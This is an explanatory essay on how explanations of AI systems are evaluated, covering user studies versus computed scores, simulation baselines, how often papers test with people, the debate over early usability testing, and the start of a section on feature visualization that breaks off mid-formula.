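# Testing explanations of AI systems with human users, and when such tests are appropriate

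## How explanations of AI systems are tested, with people and without

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that develops methods for making the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. Most current systems learn from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, and what they learn is stored as a very large set of numbers. An engineer can read all of those numbers and still not know why the system refused a particular loan or flagged a particular scan. An explanation method is a procedure that presents some aspect of a system's reasoning or behaviour in terms a person can understand. This definition is close to the one Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) use in their review of the field, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*.

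Researchers have proposed hundreds of methods for explaining AI systems. Whether an explanation helps the doctor, engineer or loan applicant who reads it is an empirical question, and researchers test it in broadly two ways. In a user study, people work with explanations or judge them, and the researcher records what they do. The other test is a computed score, which a program calculates from the model and the explanation without any participants.

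### What an explanation method produces

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) used a model in its experiments that predicts from facts about a person whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. As an invented example, suppose the model predicts "no" for a 38-year-old with a school diploma who works 40 hours a week.

A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output, such as −0.30 for education, −0.05 for working hours and +0.10 for age. LIME, a widely used method of this kind, makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the outputs, using the weights as the attribution. For an image, the features are pixels or patches, and the result is a heatmap of coloured regions laid over the picture.

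*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) defines a counterfactual explanation as the smallest change to the input that would have produced a different prediction. Here, the explanation might be that the prediction would have been "yes" if the person had a bachelor's degree and everything else were the same. Designers of these methods usually try to avoid changes that nobody can make, such as becoming younger.

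An example-based explanation points to other cases. It might show two or three people whom the model treats as most similar to the person being classified, all of them earning less than $50,000. Hase and Bansal built a model that makes its predictions by comparing cases in this way. It learns several reference cases (prototypes) for each class and gives a new record the class of the closest prototype.

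Feature attributions were the most common type of explanation in the papers that Nauta and colleagues reviewed. Most methods, like all three examples here, explained single predictions rather than the whole model.

### Three levels of evaluation

Most of the vocabulary for testing explanations comes from Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They objected that researchers judged explanations by a standard of "you'll know it when you see it". They also argued that people need explanations when they cannot write down everything they want from a system. For example, no one can list every situation in which a complex system might behave unsafely, or reduce fairness to a complete formula, so somebody has to examine the system's reasoning. A postal-code sorter needs no explanation, because the problem is well understood and mistakes do little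 harm. A test of an explanation should therefore show whether examining the reasoning helped. Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted the possible tests into three levels.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations by having real users perform the real task. If the aim is to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors make the diagnoses, and the researcher checks whether the explanations led them to catch more errors or learn something new. Doshi-Velez and Kim allow a shortened version of the task because experts have little time. They also suggest comparing the benefit with how much another person's explanation would have helped, which is a demanding standard.

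Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with lay participants instead of experts, using a simpler task that keeps the essential parts of the real one. Such studies cost less and can include far more participants. They suit general questions, such as which form of explanation people understand best when they have only seconds to read it. Researchers might ask participants to choose the better of two explanations or to predict what the model will do.

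Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. It uses a formal quantity, such as the number of features an explanation mentions, as a proxy for the explanation's quality. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this approach most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the kind of model or quantity in question, but they also allowed it where such experiments would be unethical or the method was not yet mature.

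Their scheme includes a rule that the claim should match the type of evaluation. A researcher who has found a better way to produce short decision rules can reasonably report computed scores, but one who claims that doctors will make better diagnoses has to test doctors, or at least run a closely related experiment with people. The same standard applies elsewhere in machine learning, where reporting only accuracy would not be enough to support a claim about reliability.

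The rule does not settle how much a result at one level reveals about another, which Doshi-Velez and Kim listed as an open problem. They proposed building a large matrix, with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns and measured performance in each cell, then searching it for patterns that would predict which methods suit a new task. They conceded that this would be expensive, because every cell requires a test in a real application. In 2026, Stefanowski still organised the subject by their three levels and reported that computed scores dominate the literature.

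### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can look right to a person and be wrong about the model. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to people, while faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers do harm by conflating the two. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes Camburu's definition, in which a faithful explanation describes how the model reached its decision, which is separate from giving a sound argument for the correct answer.

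Heatmaps are the standard example of explanations that are plausible but not faithful. Adebayo and colleagues, whose work Nauta and colleagues summarise, found that some heatmaps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces the outlines in a picture without using the model. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird highlighted next to the label "bird" concludes that the model relied on the bird, even though the same heatmap would have appeared whatever the model was doing.

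An accurate explanation can also look wrong. Stefanowski describes image models that kept classifying people in neckties as not smiling. If a heatmap highlighted the tie, most viewers would think the explanation was faulty, but it would be accurately showing a fault in the model. Viewers cannot tell from the image alone which of the two is at fault. Researchers can partly test the explanation by altering the model, for example by replacing its learned numbers with random ones and checking whether the explanation changes. If it hardly changes, it was not describing the model. If it does change, it has met a minimum requirement but may still be inaccurate. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore wanted faithfulness treated as a matter of degree.

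Asking people which explanation they prefer mostly measures plausibility. A survey by Zofia Frackowiak, reported by Stefanowski, collected 148 responses from students and research staff. For each photograph of a well-known animal, respondents saw heatmaps from three unnamed methods and picked up to two favourites. ProtoPNet won clearly, with 1,045 ranking points against 763 and 643 for the other two. Some of the choices matched the parts that respondents had said were important for recognising the animal, such as an elephant's trunk or a tiger's stripes. The results are therefore informative about what people look for in an animal, but weak evidence about what the network used.

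Some researchers conclude that explanations should be evaluated without people. According to objections collected by Nauta and colleagues, user studies favour simple explanations that agree with what participants already believe, and so penalise methods that accurately report a model's unexpected behaviour. This is a strong argument against using such studies to judge faithfulness, but it doesn't apply to usefulness. A printout of every number in a neural network is perfectly faithful but helps nobody, and only a test with readers can establish that a simpler version helps them.

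### Predicting the model, and why a baseline matters

A researcher can test whether participants have learned anything about the model instead of asking for their opinions, which may be unreliable. The most prominent test is forward simulation, in which participants see an input and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the researcher changes the input and asks participants to predict the new output. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version, participants instead say what change to the input would produce a given output. Both tasks are based on the idea that someone who understands a model can predict its behavior.

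The difficulty is that someone who understands only the subject matter can often anticipate it as well. Suppose an AI system answers yes-or-no questions and is right 90% of the time. A participant who always knows the correct answer, and who has never given a thought to how the system works, will "predict" it correctly on 90% of the questions. A less able participant, right 85% of the time and making mistakes unrelated to the system's, agrees with it whenever both are right or both are wrong:

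0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.78

A group that reads explanations and then scores 80% on a prediction task may have learned almost nothing from them. The study also needs a baseline score from people who make the same predictions about the same inputs without explanations. Only the difference between the two scores is evidence that the explanations helped.

It also helps to choose inputs so that the system is right on half of them and wrong on the other half. A participant who always gives the correct answer then scores exactly 50% at predicting the system's answers. With yes-or-no questions, so does any participant who is equally accurate on both halves, because greater accuracy raises the score where the system is right and lowers it by the same amount where the system is wrong. Real participants are seldom equally accurate on both halves, because questions that mislead a model often mislead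 people too. These shared mistakes push the score above 50% even when participants have no insight into the system.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found this with language models in place of human participants. They balanced the inputs in the same way and gave the language model only a description of the task and the names of the possible answers, with no explanations and no examples of how the model it had to predict behaved. On several datasets, it still matched that model's output more than 70% of the time. Even a participant who is right wherever the model is right has to reproduce 40% of the model's errors to reach 70% on balanced inputs. Balancing therefore reduces the problem, but the baseline is still just as necessary.

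Hase and Bansal ran what they described as the first simulation tests to combine these precautions. They also kept the explained examples separate from the test inputs, because a LIME explanation displays the model's predicted probability, and a participant who saw one for a test input could read off the answer. They required participants to make a prediction for every input, so that an explanation covering only a few narrow cases gained no advantage.

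Their participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken courses in computer science or statistics. Each studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted again. The researchers tested five explanation methods on two kinds of data, the income records and short excerpts from film reviews, and collected over 2,100 responses.

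Only two effects were statistically significant when Hase and Bansal divided the responses by type of data or by type of test. LIME raised accuracy on the income records by about 11 percentage points from an average baseline of 71%, with a margin of error of about 9 points either way. Prototype explanations raised accuracy on counterfactual simulation by about 10 points, with a similar margin. On the film reviews, LIME raised accuracy by 1 point, which is indistinguishable from zero. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them.

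With margins of error of 8 to 13 points, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. But only two of the twenty comparisons were significant, and chance alone would produce about one. Some of the improvement could also be practice, because all participants saw the examples again before their second round of predictions, and no group did so without explanations. In that case, the two positive results would overstate the benefit of explanations, and the failures would be stronger evidence that explanations don't help.

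### What user studies have measured

User studies can measure more than prediction. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 97 papers with user studies and grouped the outcomes under trust, understanding, usability, and the joint performance of a person and an AI system on a task. Each outcome can be measured in several ways. For trust, researchers can use a questionnaire or count how often people follow the system's advice. Only with the count can they see when people follow wrong advice, which is overreliance and not evidence of a good explanation. The two measures sometimes disagree, as when participants say they trust a system but ignore its suggestions.

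Results on understanding also depend on how it is measured. Most studies that asked participants whether they understood the model better found that explanations had a positive effect. Studies that tested understanding, through forward simulation or a similar exercise, had mixed results. One experiment in the survey helps explain the difference. When Chromik and colleagues asked participants to apply what they thought they had understood, the participants lowered their estimates of their own understanding.

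About half of the studies that compared explanations with no explanations, or with randomly generated placebo explanations, found a benefit for trust. Rong and colleagues therefore advise every researcher to include a condition without explanations. If a study only compares explanation methods with one another, even the best one may be no better than no explanation. Rong and colleagues also warn that forward simulation can be unrealistically hard in some areas, such as image recognition. They advise keeping simplified tasks close to the intended application, because even slight differences can make the results useless there.

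The size of these studies depends heavily on who takes part. In slightly more than half of them, each participant saw only one version of the system, and these studies had between about 30 and 1,250 participants. In about 30%, each participant used every version, which requires fewer people and so appeals to researchers who want specialists. One such study recruited 14 medical professionals, and another recruited five radiologists.

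### How often people take part at all

The surveys above cover only papers that contain a user study. Estimates of how common such papers are in the whole field depend heavily on the counting method.

Nauta and colleagues searched the titles of papers published at twelve leading conferences between 2014 and 2020 for words beginning with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret". From the 606 papers they found, they kept 361 that introduced, applied or evaluated an explanation method, and 312 of these introduced a new one. Of the 312, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that look reasonable and that the researchers may have picked for that reason. Some quantitative evaluation appeared in 58%, and 22% included a user study. Only 23% of the papers with user studies involved experts in the relevant field, so about 16 of the 312 included an application-grounded test. The share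 relying on anecdote alone fell over the period, but the share with user studies stayed at around 20%.

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, arrived at a far lower figure, 0.7%. Working with a librarian, they searched Scopus, a database of research literature, and found 18,254 papers and preprints whose title or abstract mentioned explainable AI or a similar phrase. Adding search terms for human involvement narrowed these to 253. The researchers read those, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the remaining 237 had tested the method with people. Those 128 are 0.7% of the original 18,254.

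The 22% and 0.7% figures are compatible because they are shares of different sets of papers. Nauta and colleagues counted only papers that introduce a method, at selective conferences. The 18,254 papers include any with the relevant words in the abstract, and many of those may only apply an existing method to a problem in chemistry or finance. Suh and colleagues accept that some scientific work of this sort doesn't need a user study, although they believe such cases are few.

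The larger difference is in how each team found the user studies. Nauta and colleagues read the main text of every paper they counted, but not the appendices, so they may have missed a few. Suh and colleagues read only the 253 papers returned by their second search, which required "human" or "user" shortly before a word such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview" in the title or abstract. The list did not include "study", so a paper whose abstract mentioned "a user study with 40 participants", and used none of the listed phrases, would have been among the 18,001 that the team did not read and in effect counted as having no human evidence.

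The 0.7% is therefore best read as a lower bound. Suh and colleagues partly anticipate this objection, noting that even a tenfold error would bring the share to only 7%. The older figure of about one in five is a better guide to how often the inventors of an explanation method test it on people, though it covers only leading conferences up to 2020. Suh and colleagues also found that, of the 237 papers whose abstracts used the language of human evaluation, 46% had not tested their method with people. This share does not depend on the size of the database. Some of these papers had compared the method's output with labels that people had supplied earlier, and others claimed that the method was explainable by design.

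The 128 papers that did test with people often did so poorly. Thirteen of them never gave the number of participants, and many left out the participants' expertise or their relationship to the researchers. The participants were frequently students rather than the pilots, doctors or security analysts who would use the system, and some studies had only two or three experts in total. Many asked questions that were almost certain to favor the method, such as whether the participant found it explainable, yes or no, or whether it was better than an alternative full of grammatical errors.

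Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) wrote a review for the explainable-AI programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. The review, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, urged the field to describe participants, tasks and control conditions as fully as experimental psychologists do. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) later examined 121 user studies from 100 articles. The studies had between 3 and 680 participants, with an average of 95. Half omitted the participants' ages, and only 34 reported how much the participants knew about AI.

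## The argument that early user testing suppresses new ideas

*Usability Evaluation Considered Harmful (Some of the Time)*, by Greenberg and Buxton, argues that a user test at the wrong time can end work on an idea that deserved more. Both were senior researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies how people use computers. By 2008, researchers in the field were already expected to run user studies, and Greenberg and Buxton thought this expectation was doing harm. They were writing about usability evaluation, which measures how accurately, quickly and contentedly people complete tasks with software, usually in a laboratory. Both had practised and recommended it for decades, and Buxton had co-written one of the first papers advising designers to build, test and rebuild in cycles. Their argument is relevant to explainable AI, where user studies are so few that the obvious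 remedy is to demand more.

*Usability Evaluation Considered Harmful (Some of the Time)*, a 2007 technical report, states in its abstract that evaluation during brainstorming can "kill" creative ideas and that nobody should use traditional usability evaluation to validate a very early design. The abstract of the version published in 2008 changes "kill" to "mute" and drops the flat prohibition. The 2008 version argues that researchers should start from the question and choose whichever method answers it, even if that method is not an evaluation.

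### A required method and the weak tests it produces

Greenberg and Buxton cite a review by Barkhuus and Rode of 24 years of papers from CHI, the leading conference in human-computer interaction. The review found that by the end of that period almost every accepted paper included some evaluation. About 70% of the recent evaluations were quantitative and about 25% qualitative. Greenberg and Buxton often heard colleagues say that a paper without a quantitative study had little chance of acceptance. They concluded that researchers were choosing the experiment first and then finding a problem to fit it, or emphasizing whichever part of their real problem an experiment could measure.

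The resulting experiments are often easy to pass. Someone who has invented a new kind of menu will tend to compare it with an old one on tasks that suit the new one, often without realising it. Greenberg and Buxton call this an existence proof, because it shows only that the new technique does better in at least one situation, and they expect inventors to be able to find one. In a risky test, the researcher looks for the conditions under which the technique is most likely to fail, so passing gives it much stronger support.

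Other teams could run the risky tests later, but reviewers tend to reject replications as work somebody has already done. Greenberg and Buxton add that reviewers apply this objection most harshly to unfamiliar technology. Reviewers who know menus well will accept a study of a slight difference between two menus, but they see a second study of a large touch surface as a repeat of the first. The field therefore requires a weak test before publication and discourages the stronger tests that should follow.

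None of this suppresses ideas in itself. If inventors choose favourable tasks, most new techniques should pass, and the more likely error is that poor ones pass too. A test can suppress a good idea only if the idea is at a disadvantage, either because it is unfinished or because its rival has been refined for years.

### Sketches mistaken for prototypes

Greenberg and Buxton think that early designs face those odds. They describe an early design as a sketch, which suggests an idea and leaves most of it undeveloped. Designers build a prototype, which approximates the finished product, to find out whether the product will work. Nobody mistakes a drawing on paper for a prototype, but a sketch can also be a running program, which looks finished. People who test it as though it were a prototype will find serious faults, and it will probably lose any comparison with an established design.

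Testing can also commit a team to its first idea. The testers list the faults, the designers fix them, and after several rounds the team has a polished version of whatever it tried first. Greenberg and Buxton compare this to hill climbing, a search procedure that only steps uphill and so stops at the top of the nearest hill, even if there is a higher one elsewhere. They would rather a team sketch many ideas, criticise them side by side and choose the most promising before testing and refining.

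Common usability methods add to the problem because they mostly record faults. When participants think aloud as they work, the researcher gets a list of places where they got stuck but no list of benefits. A clumsy design with a large eventual benefit can then look worse than a familiar design with few faults and little benefit.

### Inventions whose uses nobody foresaw

A user test can give a misleading result even for a working invention if people have not yet discovered what it is for. Greenberg and Buxton distinguish usability from usefulness, and point out that people used early airline-booking websites heavily even though the sites were dreadful to use. Competition later made them more usable.

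The evidence offered for this argument is mostly historical. In 1901 Guglielmo Marconi sent the three clicks of the letter S across the Atlantic by radio. He had to raise the aerial with balloons, the signal was barely audible, and many scientists thought he had heard atmospheric noise. Marconi reportedly expected radio to serve ships, and he did not foresee broadcasting. Early cars were noisy, unreliable and hard to drive, and manufacturers worked on comfort and ease of use only after the public had accepted cars.

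The examples from computing follow the same pattern. Vannevar Bush's Memex, a 1945 proposal for linked microfilm records, inspired hypertext and the web, although Bush never built it and intended it only for knowledge workers. Ivan Sutherland's Sketchpad (1963) was a drawing program that people operated with a light pen, buttons, switches and knobs. Sutherland did not evaluate it, and Greenberg and Buxton think its complicated controls and poor display would have made it do badly in a test. Douglas Engelbart's NLS, which he demonstrated in 1968, strongly influenced graphical interfaces, but he intended it for highly trained office workers. Judging by how the technology later spread, a test in 1968 would have involved the wrong people doing the wrong tasks. Greenberg and Buxton conclude that until a culture has grown up around the use of an innovation, a standard usability test of it is almost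 pointless, except for finding small faults.

### The alternatives, and the replies

Greenberg and Buxton wanted inventors, at a minimum, to explain why they made their design decisions, what else they considered and what problems they expect, rather than substitute slick demonstrations for tests. Case studies and scenarios of use could add support. Their model was the architecture school design studio, where a designer presents unfinished work to senior and junior colleagues who challenge its assumptions and suggest changes. They still thought usability evaluation would be the right method more often than not. They accepted an existence proof for really novel ideas, but for modest variations on established designs they asked for riskier tests, and they wanted researchers to publish data and software so that others could repeat the work.

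The dispute predates their paper. In 2003 Henry Lieberman attacked CHI's insistence on evaluation, and Shumin Zhai replied that the existing methods, whatever their faults, were better than nothing. In 2007 Cockton argued that the real problem was a lack of methods suited to different stages of design and different kinds of designer.

An attendee's blog post, Ghostweather's *CHI 2008 Conf* (2008), describes the session at which Greenberg and Buxton presented the paper, with commentaries by Bonnie John, Tom Rodden and Dan Olsen. Some speakers disputed the counts of paper types. Others blamed the pressure to publish, which leaves researchers, especially graduate students, no time to pursue a risky invention over several years. That pressure would explain a shortage of bold work even if usability tests had no effect. Another point raised was that sister conferences regularly accepted riskier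 design work, so an idea rejected by CHI could still be published elsewhere.

The blogger also doubted whether CHI's mostly academic reviewers had enough practical design experience to recognise good design without a test. This is a serious problem for the studio model, which depends on the critics' judgement. It is probably worse in explainable AI, because most inventors of explanation methods have never watched anyone use one, whereas architects can visit finished buildings and see how people live in them.

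### How a small test loses good ideas

Part of the argument can be made with arithmetic. Suppose, using invented numbers, that researchers have 100 early ideas for explaining a model, of which ten work and 90 have no effect. Each working idea raises people's scores on some task by half a standard deviation, conventionally called a medium effect, so the average person who sees the explanation would outscore about 69% of people who don't. The researchers test each idea on 20 people who see the explanation and 20 who don't, and keep it only if the improvement is statistically significant at the usual two-sided 5% threshold.

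A test of this size detects a medium effect about 34% of the time, so about seven of the ten good ideas fail. The table compares this with results under other conditions.

| Test applied to all 100 ideas | Good ideas kept, of 10 | Useless ideas kept, of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people per group, keep if significantly better | 3 | 2 |
| The same test, but rough early versions deliver only half the effect | 1 | 2 |
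| 64 people per group, keep if significantly better | 8 | 2 |
| 20 people per group, keep if the average is higher at all | 9 | 45 |

The second row illustrates Greenberg and Buxton's complaint about sketches with numbers. If a confusing layout halves the benefit of an explanation, the test misses nearly all of the good ideas. The larger test in the third row detects most of them, but it requires 12,800 participants instead of 4,000 to test the 100 ideas.

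The last row uses the same small groups as the first and still keeps nine of the ten. The losses in the first row therefore come from treating a non-significant result as a failure, even though a result from 40 people is often compatible with a worthwhile benefit. Keeping 45 useless ideas is reasonable if a stricter test will follow, as it does when a team moves from cheap tests to expensive ones.

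Small tests also exaggerate the effects of the good ideas that pass. With 20 people per group, the observed difference has to reach about 0.64 standard deviations to be significant, more than the true effect of 0.5. A later, larger study then tends to seem disappointing because it finds a smaller effect.

The illustration depends on the assumed size of the effect. If good ideas raised scores by a full standard deviation, the original test would detect about 87% of them. Small samples are therefore most likely to miss modest improvements, but Greenberg and Buxton were mainly worried about radical inventions. If early tests reject those, the reason has to be that the ideas were immature or that the test used the wrong task.

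### What the historical examples can support

The arithmetic shows that early tests can lead people to discard good ideas, but neither it nor the histories can show how often this happens. Nobody ran a usability test on Memex or Sketchpad, so their influence is not evidence that a poor result would have stopped them. Marconi's transmission is the closest to an early test on the list, and its unimpressive result did not stop the development of radio.

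The list also includes only successes. To judge the policy of not testing, one would need to know how many untested visions came to nothing and how many abandoned ideas would have succeeded. The second number is hard to find because abandoned ideas leave little trace, but a research group could estimate it by continuing to develop a random sample of the ideas that failed its early tests. Greenberg and Buxton offer no evidence of this kind, and Barkhuus and Rode's count shows only that evaluation was common.

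User testing was uncommon in some neighbouring fields. In *Towards Better User Studies in Computer Graphics and Vision*, Bylinskii, Herman and colleagues (2023) found that only 3 of the 103 papers at SIGGRAPH 2008, a leading computer graphics conference, included studies with human evaluation. Comparing the inventiveness of the two fields would be a first step in testing the argument, but they differ in too many other ways for the result to settle much.

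Bylinskii and colleagues also describe a case in which a demand for user studies nearly led to the rejection of a good paper. Two reviewers for ICLR 2022, a machine-learning conference, gave the paper very low scores, partly because it had no user study. The paper presented a software library that thousands of people had been using for years, but the authors had left this out to stay anonymous. The conference accepted the paper and rebuked the reviewers. This case is better evidence than the historical examples that requiring user studies for every paper has drawbacks, but it offers little evidence about testing too early because the software was mature.

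### How the argument reached explainable AI

In their review of how researchers evaluate explanations, Nauta and colleagues cite Greenberg and Buxton on the risk that early user studies will quash creative ideas or promote poor ones. They then report, as a consequence of this warning, Miller and colleagues' view that proxy studies, which measure a stand-in for the outcome of interest, are especially valid in early development. According to Nauta and colleagues, Miller and colleagues also wanted more intensive evaluation with people before a method could have real-world impact.

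Doshi-Velez and Kim make a similar allowance for immature methods, although they prefer computed scores where experiments with people have already validated the kind of model in question. A new way of calculating feature attributions can meet both conditions, because researchers have already tested attributions with users. The allowance is weakest for new kinds of explanation, the radical ideas that Greenberg and Buxton most wanted to protect. A user study seems premature for an explanation of this sort, but nobody has studied anything like it with users, so there is little reason to trust the computed scores either.

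Computed scores are also poorly suited to the problem they described. They recommended critique, design rationale and case studies, and they objected to comparing an unfinished idea with a polished rival on a single measure of performance. A benchmark of explanation methods is that kind of comparison. It can eliminate a promising method as quickly as a user study can, possibly on a measure that nobody has checked against people. The better reason for using scores early is that small changes to a method's settings can generate thousands of different explanations, far more than anyone could test with participants, as Qi and colleagues observe in a passage quoted by Nauta and colleagues.

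Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, defended papers without user studies on different grounds, and did not cite Greenberg and Buxton. They list eight misconceptions in explainable AI, and the sixth is that every paper in the field needs human studies. They argue that this belief conflates the question of what counts as an explanation of a phenomenon with the question of which possible explanation is good for a particular person. In their view, the first is a matter for conceptual analysis and mathematics, and only well-designed studies with people can answer the second.

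The heatmaps that resemble edge detectors are a convenient example because they would not explain the model however many viewers they satisfied. In another of Freiesleben and König's examples, the usefulness of an explanation depends on what the person wants to do with it. Learning that a younger person would have got the loan doesn't help a rejected applicant who wants to know what to do next, but it is exactly what an applicant needs to challenge the decision as age discrimination.

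Freiesleben and König want the conceptual work to come before user testing because there are unlimited possible explanations, and a researcher needs some theory to decide which are worth testing. This seems a sounder reason to delay testing than the fear of suppressing new ideas, since it doesn't require guessing what would have happened to abandoned inventions. Others go further and judge interpretability by the standards of natural science, where a discovery can be valuable before it helps any user.

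Freiesleben and König also allow only a limited delay in user testing. Formal evaluation can be enough if earlier studies have already tested that type of explanation with people, or if the explanation isn't meant for a reader. For example, some researchers use explanation methods to estimate a quantity, and they can compare methods by speed and accuracy. But if a method is supposed to help developers debug their models, Freiesleben and König expect a study of whether it does. If a conceptually sound tool fails to guide people, they recommend modifying it, as in the illustration above.

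They are just as critical of benchmarks. They say researchers often define a formal property, optimise their own method for it, and then compare it with methods that other people designed for other purposes. This resembles what Greenberg and Buxton call an existence proof, but without human participants.

### Whether an explanation method is like an interface

Some of Greenberg and Buxton's points also apply to explanations of AI systems. People see an explanation method's output through a display, so a bad colour scale can make a faithful heatmap hard to read, just as a bad layout can make a good program hard to use. Unfamiliar formats also take practice, and a chart that baffles doctors in a half-hour session may become useful after a month of daily work.

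The argument from later adoption applies less well to explanations. Adoption can correct an early misjudgment of an interface because users generally notice when software fails to do what they want. An airline passenger, for example, knows whether they got the ticket. But someone who reads a plausible but unfaithful explanation may never learn that it was wrong, so a convincing method that misleads people could become popular. Waiting to see what catches on is therefore riskier with explanations than with menus or web browsers.

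Claims about explanation methods also tend to be more specific than Bush's vision of a new way of working, whose value no experiment in 1945 could have settled. The claim that a heatmap helps a radiologist notice a model's mistakes concerns a known task and a known kind of user, and Greenberg and Buxton considered usability evaluation appropriate under those conditions. Many new methods are variations on feature attribution, and Greenberg and Buxton asked for harder tests of variations on established ideas.

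Greenberg and Buxton were objecting to a conference where nearly every paper included an evaluation. In explainable AI, by contrast, only about one in five papers introducing a method at leading conferences included a user study. A warning against testing out of habit is less urgent in that field, and it can easily become an excuse for never testing.

### Early studies that reject nothing

The warning applies mainly to summative studies, which test whether a finished or nearly finished method works, usually against a baseline. A formative study takes place earlier and helps shape the design, often through interviews or observation, and need not produce a pass or a fail. Greenberg and Buxton allow for this in a footnote, where they grant that small trial deployments of home technology are worthwhile as a way to inform critique and reflection.

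Bylinskii and colleagues, most of whom worked at the software company Adobe, argue for involving people early. They complain that researchers in graphics and vision typically run a user study at the end of a project, as an afterthought or because a reviewer asked for one. By then there is no time to improve anything. They have often seen researchers offer a tool to industry after months or years of work, only to learn that it did not address the intended users' needs.

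Their remedy is needfinding, in which researchers watch and interview prospective users before building anything. Shugrina's team wanted to improve the colour picker in digital painting software and began by studying how artists use their palettes in daily work. The team then built a digital palette that imitated the way physical paint mixes, and a different group of artists found it useful. Zhao's team watched professional icon designers collect reference pictures and recombine parts of them, then built a tool to automate that step. Novices worked faster with it than with conventional tools and were happy to use it for finished icons, but professionals wanted it only for trying out ideas.

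These are also success stories, which Bylinskii and colleagues collected by interviewing the teams involved. They cite research linking needfinding to successful commercial products, but offer only their belief that academic projects would benefit in the same way. The case for early involvement therefore shares some of the weakness of the case against early testing. But involving users early carries less risk, since a few unnecessary interviews waste less effort than building a tool that nobody wants.

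The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Bylinskii and colleagues cite Greenberg and Buxton with approval, agree that measuring too early discourages innovation, and would rather see no user study than a perfunctory one. They add that a design too rough for a numerical comparison may be at the best stage for learning what people need.

Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) provide an example in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*. They interviewed nine doctors and five computer-science teachers for an average of 72 minutes each. The doctors imagined using an AI system that recommends drug doses, and the teachers imagined one that places students in courses. Each participant saw a screen mock-up with no working buttons. When participants wanted to use a feature, the interviewers asked what they expected it to do. The study did not test any explanation method, so its results could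 not be a reason to reject one.

Mansi and colleagues used the interviews to compile a catalogue of 12 kinds of information that participants wanted and 60 actions they would take with it. Participants most often mentioned cross-references to sources they already trusted, such as medical research or state teaching standards. An explanation method that describes only the model's calculations would not supply these. Most of the actions were mental, such as recognising a new option or deciding whether to believe the output. The researchers counted 2,190 of these, compared with 270 actions in the outside world and 200 within the system. A later test that recorded only clicks would miss most of what participants said they wanted from an explanation.

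The participants also did not distinguish between the model, the explanation and the rest of the interface. If a doctor in a later study complains that "the AI" does not fit the work, the problem could be in any of the three. This is useful to learn before writing a questionnaire.

The catalogue is a source of hypotheses and cannot show that any explanation works. Participants described what they would do with a system that did not exist, and Bylinskii and colleagues warn against asking people to predict their own behaviour because people are bad at it. The realistic scenarios may have reduced this problem, but Mansi and colleagues did not compare the predictions with what anyone later did.

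Formative work can also narrow a project without rejecting any ideas. Greenberg and Buxton cite Clayton Christensen, a scholar of business innovation, who observed that customers often fail to see how a new technology could be useful to them. Doctors, for example, can readily ask for links to medical research but are unlikely to ask for a kind of explanation that nobody has invented yet. Interviews are a good way to learn what problems people have, but they reveal less about the full range of solutions.

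### When the studies take place

In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) reviewed 82 studies and remarked that researchers usually run user studies at a late prototype stage because they take so much time and money. This is the reviewers' impression, not a count. Their selection also favoured later work, because they excluded studies in which a person secretly plays the part of the AI system, a technique often used early in development. They removed 19 papers for this reason at the final stage of screening.

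Most of the studies examined a prototype at a single point in time. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues say this is one reason only two of the 82 studies considered whether clinicians would be willing to delegate decisions to the system, since that willingness develops with repeated use. Greenberg and Buxton's point about first reactions applies to these studies too, even though the systems were no longer sketches.

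Many of the studies were small as well as late. Of the 41 that were purely quantitative, 21 had 16 participants or fewer, and only six of those 21 listed the sample size as a limitation. A study that split 16 participants into two groups of eight would have about a 15% chance of detecting the medium effect in the illustration. Having every participant use both versions would usually improve the odds. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues advise researchers who can find only a few participants to run a thorough qualitative study with them instead of a small quantitative test.

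## Feature visualization, developed first and tested later

Feature visualization is a method for showing what one small part of an image-recognition network responds to. A program generates a picture that makes this part respond as strongly as possible, and a researcher studies the picture to work out what the part detects. Erhan and colleagues introduced the technique in 2009. Other researchers refined it for a decade and based many studies of neural networks on it. The first controlled test of whether the pictures help people predict a network's internal responses came only in 2020. Feature visualization was therefore developed for a long time without user testing, as Greenberg and Buxton wanted for new ideas, and later experiments give some indication of the drawbacks of this delay.

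### How the images are made

A convolutional neural network passes a picture through dozens of layers. Each layer contains many units, and each unit computes how strongly some pattern is present at every position in the picture. The unit's activation is the average over all positions. Much of the work on feature visualization used InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), a network trained to classify photographs using ImageNet, a large labelled collection.

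To visualize a unit, the program usually starts with random noise. It calculates for every pixel whether a slightly higher or lower value would raise the activation, changes all the pixels a little in the helpful direction, and repeats. This procedure is called gradient ascent. The network's learned numbers stay fixed throughout, and only the picture changes. If x is the picture and a(x) is the unit's activation, a typical step is:

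x_new = x + η · ∇ₓ[a(x) − λR(x)]

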